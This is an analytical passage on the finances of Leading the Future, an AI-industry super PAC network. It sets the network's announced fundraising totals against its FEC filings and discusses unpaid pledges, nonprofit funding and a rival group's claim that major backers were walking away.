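The same passage seems to double the couple's other large gift. It reports that each of them gave MAGA Inc. $25 million, but Gizmodo puts their joint total at $25 million, and Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports a single gift of that size. Lake then cites The Information for a total of roughly $75 million to "Trump-aligned super PACs". The article's own figures add up to $100 million with LTF included and $50 million without it. The $75 million could be the $25 million for MAGA Inc. plus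 the full $50 million pledge, in which case that total would include the unpaid half too.

Mistaking the Brockmans' $50 million pledge for money paid inflates outside donations to the LTF network's super PACs from $75.85 million to $100.85 million. It also makes the couple appear to have given as much as a16z, with each supplying just under half of the total.

### Has any later filing shown another gift?

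No record up to early December 2026 shows a further gift from the Brockmans. Stan reports that the couple gave nothing in the first or second quarter, and their only gifts in Citation Needed's December donor list are still those of 12 September 2025. The affiliates' receipts show no gift from them either.

The Brockmans could still have made a payment after mid-October, because the December list may not include the post-general reports. Any gift they made after 23 November will first appear in the year-end report.

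## How the announced totals compare with the filings

Every fundraising total the network has announced has been at least $64 million higher than the gifts its super PACs reported to the FEC for the same period, even counting later filings. The Brockmans' unpaid $25 million probably accounts for part of that gap.

| Announced | Announced total | LTF's receipts, including interest | Outside gifts to all the network's super PACs | Gap between the total and the gifts |
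|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | $100 million | $25.10 million by 22 August 2025 | $25.10 million | $74.90 million |
| 30 January 2026 | $125 million | $50.31 million by 31 December 2025 | $50.85 million | $74.15 million |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | $75.54 million by 31 March 2026 | $75.85 million | More than $64.15 million |

The network does not appear to have announced a higher total since April. The outside gifts on Citation Needed's list were also unchanged in early December, at $75.85 million.

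News stories often treated the announced money as if LTF already had it. Fortune (2025) wrote at the launch that the super PAC "is putting $100 million toward" AI-friendly politicians, when it had received about a quarter of that. The $180 million figure that Campaign Legal Center published in September 2026 includes money from Anthropic, which funds the opposing side, so it is not an updated total for LTF.

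### Smaller mismatches at the end of 2025

Two figures for the money raised in 2025 are in circulation, $50.3 million and $50.8 million. The lower one is LTF's own receipts. The higher one, from Bloomberg Government's story, is probably the $50.85 million that outside donors gave the whole network. (LTF's receipts plus Conway's gift alone come to $50.81 million, so the match isn't proof.)

The cash figures are further apart. The network said it entered 2026 with $70 million, but Bloomberg Government found only $49.6 million in the committees' filings. NOTUS (2026) lists $39.3 million at LTF, nearly $5.4 million at Think Big and, for American Mission, $5.25 million in one paragraph and $5 million in another. The $5 million figure must be about right, because $5.25 million would push the total to $49.9 million. American Mission had received $5.25 million, so NOTUS seems to have reported its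 receipts as cash in one of the paragraphs.

The announced cash was $20.4 million more than the three super PACs held. Nonprofits probably held the difference, since the announced figures also covered them.

Citation Needed's page shows Think Big raising $5.5 million and spending $18.7 million, because the tracker leaves out most of LTF's transfers. It also lists the network's remaining cash as $0. This is almost certainly a missing value, since the same page shows the network raising more than twice what it spent.

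### What was the other $74 million?

The $125 million announced for 2025 is $74.15 million more than the $50.85 million in the filings. Some of the difference went to nonprofits, and the rest was probably pledges. This is an inference, because the network is not on record as saying that it counted pledges, but its own cash figure makes it hard to believe that the rest was money already received.

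Donors had probably not paid the full $125 million by the end of the year. If they had, the nonprofits would have received about $74.65 million, including $500,000 from LTF. The nonprofits had only about $20.4 million left at the end of the year, so they would have spent about $54 million, though Build American AI launched only in October. That is more than the $37.6 million that Citation Needed counts for all the network's independent expenditures in the whole campaign, and it would have been very hard to spend that much in three months without anyone noticing.

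The April announcement also suggests that the January total included at least some of a $25 million payment that a16z had not yet made. The announced total rose by $15 million or a little more between January and April, while LTF reported to the FEC that it received $25 million from a16z in the first three months of the year. If the January total had included only money already paid, a16z's payment would have raised it to $150 million. The network favors large figures in its announcements, so it would probably not have described $150 million as "more than $140 million".

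The Blaze's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* reports that the latest donations "added to" the $125 million raised in 2025. The filings don't match that account, although it is the natural way to read the two announcements.

The network probably counted two pledges that were still unpaid at the time of the January announcement. A16z paid its second $25 million twelve days later, and the Brockmans were due to pay theirs by the end of March. Together these make $50 million, close to the $54 million that was neither in the bank nor plausibly spent. The table below assumes that the network counted both.

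| Part of the announced total | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside gifts in FEC reports | $50.85 million | $75.85 million |
| a16z's second payment, still to come | $25 million | Paid, so included above |
| The Brockmans' second payment, still to come | $25 million | $25 million |
| Remainder, mostly nonprofits | $24.15 million | At least $39.15 million |
| **Announced total** | **$125 million** | **More than $140 million** |

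On this reading, the nonprofits received about $24 million from outside donors in 2025 and spent a little over $4 million of their money. That is believable for a new group running ads about legislation. The remainder grew by about $15 million by April, but the filings can't show whether the nonprofits received more or donors made new pledges.

The launch total may have worked the same way, since two commitments of $50 million make exactly $100 million. This is only limited evidence, because round numbers often match by accident, and counting a16z's gifts twice also produces almost exactly $125 million.

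### Build American AI's budget and funders

LTF's $500,000 gift is the only payment to Build American AI in the network's federal filings up to March 2026. The cash figures suggest that the network's nonprofits had received at least $20 million by the end of 2025. Based on the announced total, they could have received as much as $74 million. The best estimate is about $24 million, of which LTF's gift would be 2%. NOTUS refers to nonprofit "groups," so some of the money may have gone to nonprofits other than Build American AI.

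This money can still affect elections. NOTUS explains that a nonprofit can run ads that name candidates and criticise or praise their records on AI. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", the nonprofit generally has to report only to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), once a year.

Build American AI's director reportedly named OpenAI as one of its four funders, which OpenAI and Brockman reportedly denied. Both the director and the company should know whether OpenAI gave money. The director may have said "OpenAI" and meant Brockman, as people often do when writing about LTF, but Brockman's denial makes that less likely if it also covered his own money. OpenAI's June statement left out nonprofits, so it doesn't settle the matter. Without a record of a payment, there isn't enough evidence to call OpenAI a funder.

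The nonprofit's tax return, Form 990, would help with the amounts but not with the names. It would show:

- total revenue and spending for the year
- what the group paid its leaders and its largest contractors
- grants to other organisations
- the size of each large gift, without the donor's name

A reader might learn that someone gave $10 million, but not whether the donor was OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz or someone not yet publicly named. The IRS may not know either, because in 2020 it stopped requiring groups of this type to report their donors' names.

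The return would be a good test of the estimate above. Revenue of about $24 million for 2025 would mean pledges filled most of the gap, while revenue near $74 million would mean they didn't. Readers would also need to check the balance sheet for pledges receivable, because some nonprofits record a promised gift as revenue before the donor pays.

If Build American AI uses the calendar year, its 2025 return was due in May 2026, or in mid-November with the standard extension. The group has to give a copy to anyone who asks. Some donors' own filings would also show their gifts. Another nonprofit would have to list a large grant on its return, and a political committee would have to report its gift, as LTF did. A private company would not have to publish anything.

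### Did new money arrive after March 2026?

The June balance that Axios reported implies that Leading the Future (LTF) took in only about $0.7 million in the second quarter, if its running costs stayed at their first-quarter level. Bank interest would account for about a third of that if LTF earned as much interest as in the first quarter. The rest could be small gifts or supplier refunds, or costs may have been lower than this estimate assumes.

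Koltai's article of 2 November suggests that the Brockmans, a16z and a16z's founders made no further large gifts in the third quarter. It says that, according to FEC filings, the network had received $125 million from them. This total counts a16z's $50 million twice, as Campaign Legal Center (2026) did in its May complaint, when the latest LTF report ended on 31 March. Koltai was using newer data, because she put LTF's disbursements at about $52 million, and LTF had paid out only about $45 million by the end of June. Her total was still almost the same as the complaint's, and it should have been higher if any of these donors had made another large gift over the summer.

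Other sources from the autumn are consistent with this. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a Fortune review of the filings that listed Andreessen and Horowitz at $25 million each, the same as in February. Transformer lists no new large donor to Think Big up to 14 October. LTF had sent Think Big another $4.5 million since June, but this was a transfer of existing money within the network.

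Cash balances are a weaker check, since they also depend on spending. The published figures are:

| Date | Cash on hand | Held by |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $51.14 million | LTF |
| 30 June 2026 | $31.5 million | LTF |
| 14 October 2026 | $1.94 million | Think Big |
| Latest filings before 29 October 2026 | $34 million | The whole network |
| Early November 2026 | Just over $20 million | The network, according to Stan |

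The $34 million figure comes from Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis. LTF's $31.5 million in June leaves out whatever the affiliates held, so the $2.5 million difference is not a measure of what the network raised over the summer.

The drop of about $14 million, from $34 million to just over $20 million, is more informative. Stan, citing Wired, puts the network's general election spending at about $10 million, some of which it had probably spent before the drop began. A large new gift in those weeks would have made the drop smaller, unless the network spent the gift on something else. However, the November figure might cover only LTF, or it might be an estimate based on earlier filings, in which case it could not reveal a new gift.

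Building the Future is the committee most likely to have a new donor, since Transformer lists no receipts to match its $2.51 million of spending. LTF probably provided the money, since it had plenty of cash and had funded the other affiliates. But a company with an interest in data centres would also have had an obvious reason to give, because the committee was set up to support them.

The post-general reports would list any late gift to LTF or Building the Future, along with the donor's name. Until the trackers include those receipts, $75.85 million is the best figure for outside gifts, but not a final total for the election.

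### Were the biggest backers "walking away"?

Public First, the rival network, reportedly claimed in October 2026 that LTF's biggest backers were "walking away". This is half right.

A16z and the Brockmans together gave 99% of LTF's outside money on record. The Brockmans stopped halfway through their pledge. When Public First made its claim, a16z had given nothing more on record for eight months, and no one had replaced either of them. The network announced new totals in August, January and April but not again before the election, which also suggests that fundraising had stalled.

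But a16z had paid $50 million, and there is no sign that it had promised more. LTF also had little need to ask for more, since it ended June with $31.5 million and the network still had tens of millions in October. A donor could wait without having lost faith in the project. It would be fair to say a16z had walked away if it had refused a request, asked for its money back or publicly broken with LTF. There is no record of it doing any of these, and LTF reported no refunds to donors up to 31 March.

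Public First had an obvious interest in making its opponent look weak, and its own finances are harder to check. Much of its money goes through Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to report its donors. According to Axios, one of its leaders, the former congressman Brad Carson, said in April that it had more than $50 million in cash. Its only disclosed donation at that point was $20 million from Anthropic. Koltai puts Anthropic's total at $40 million by November. Verifying Carson's figure presents the same problem as with Build American AI.

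A16z's next payment, if there is one, will be better evidence than anything Public First says about it.
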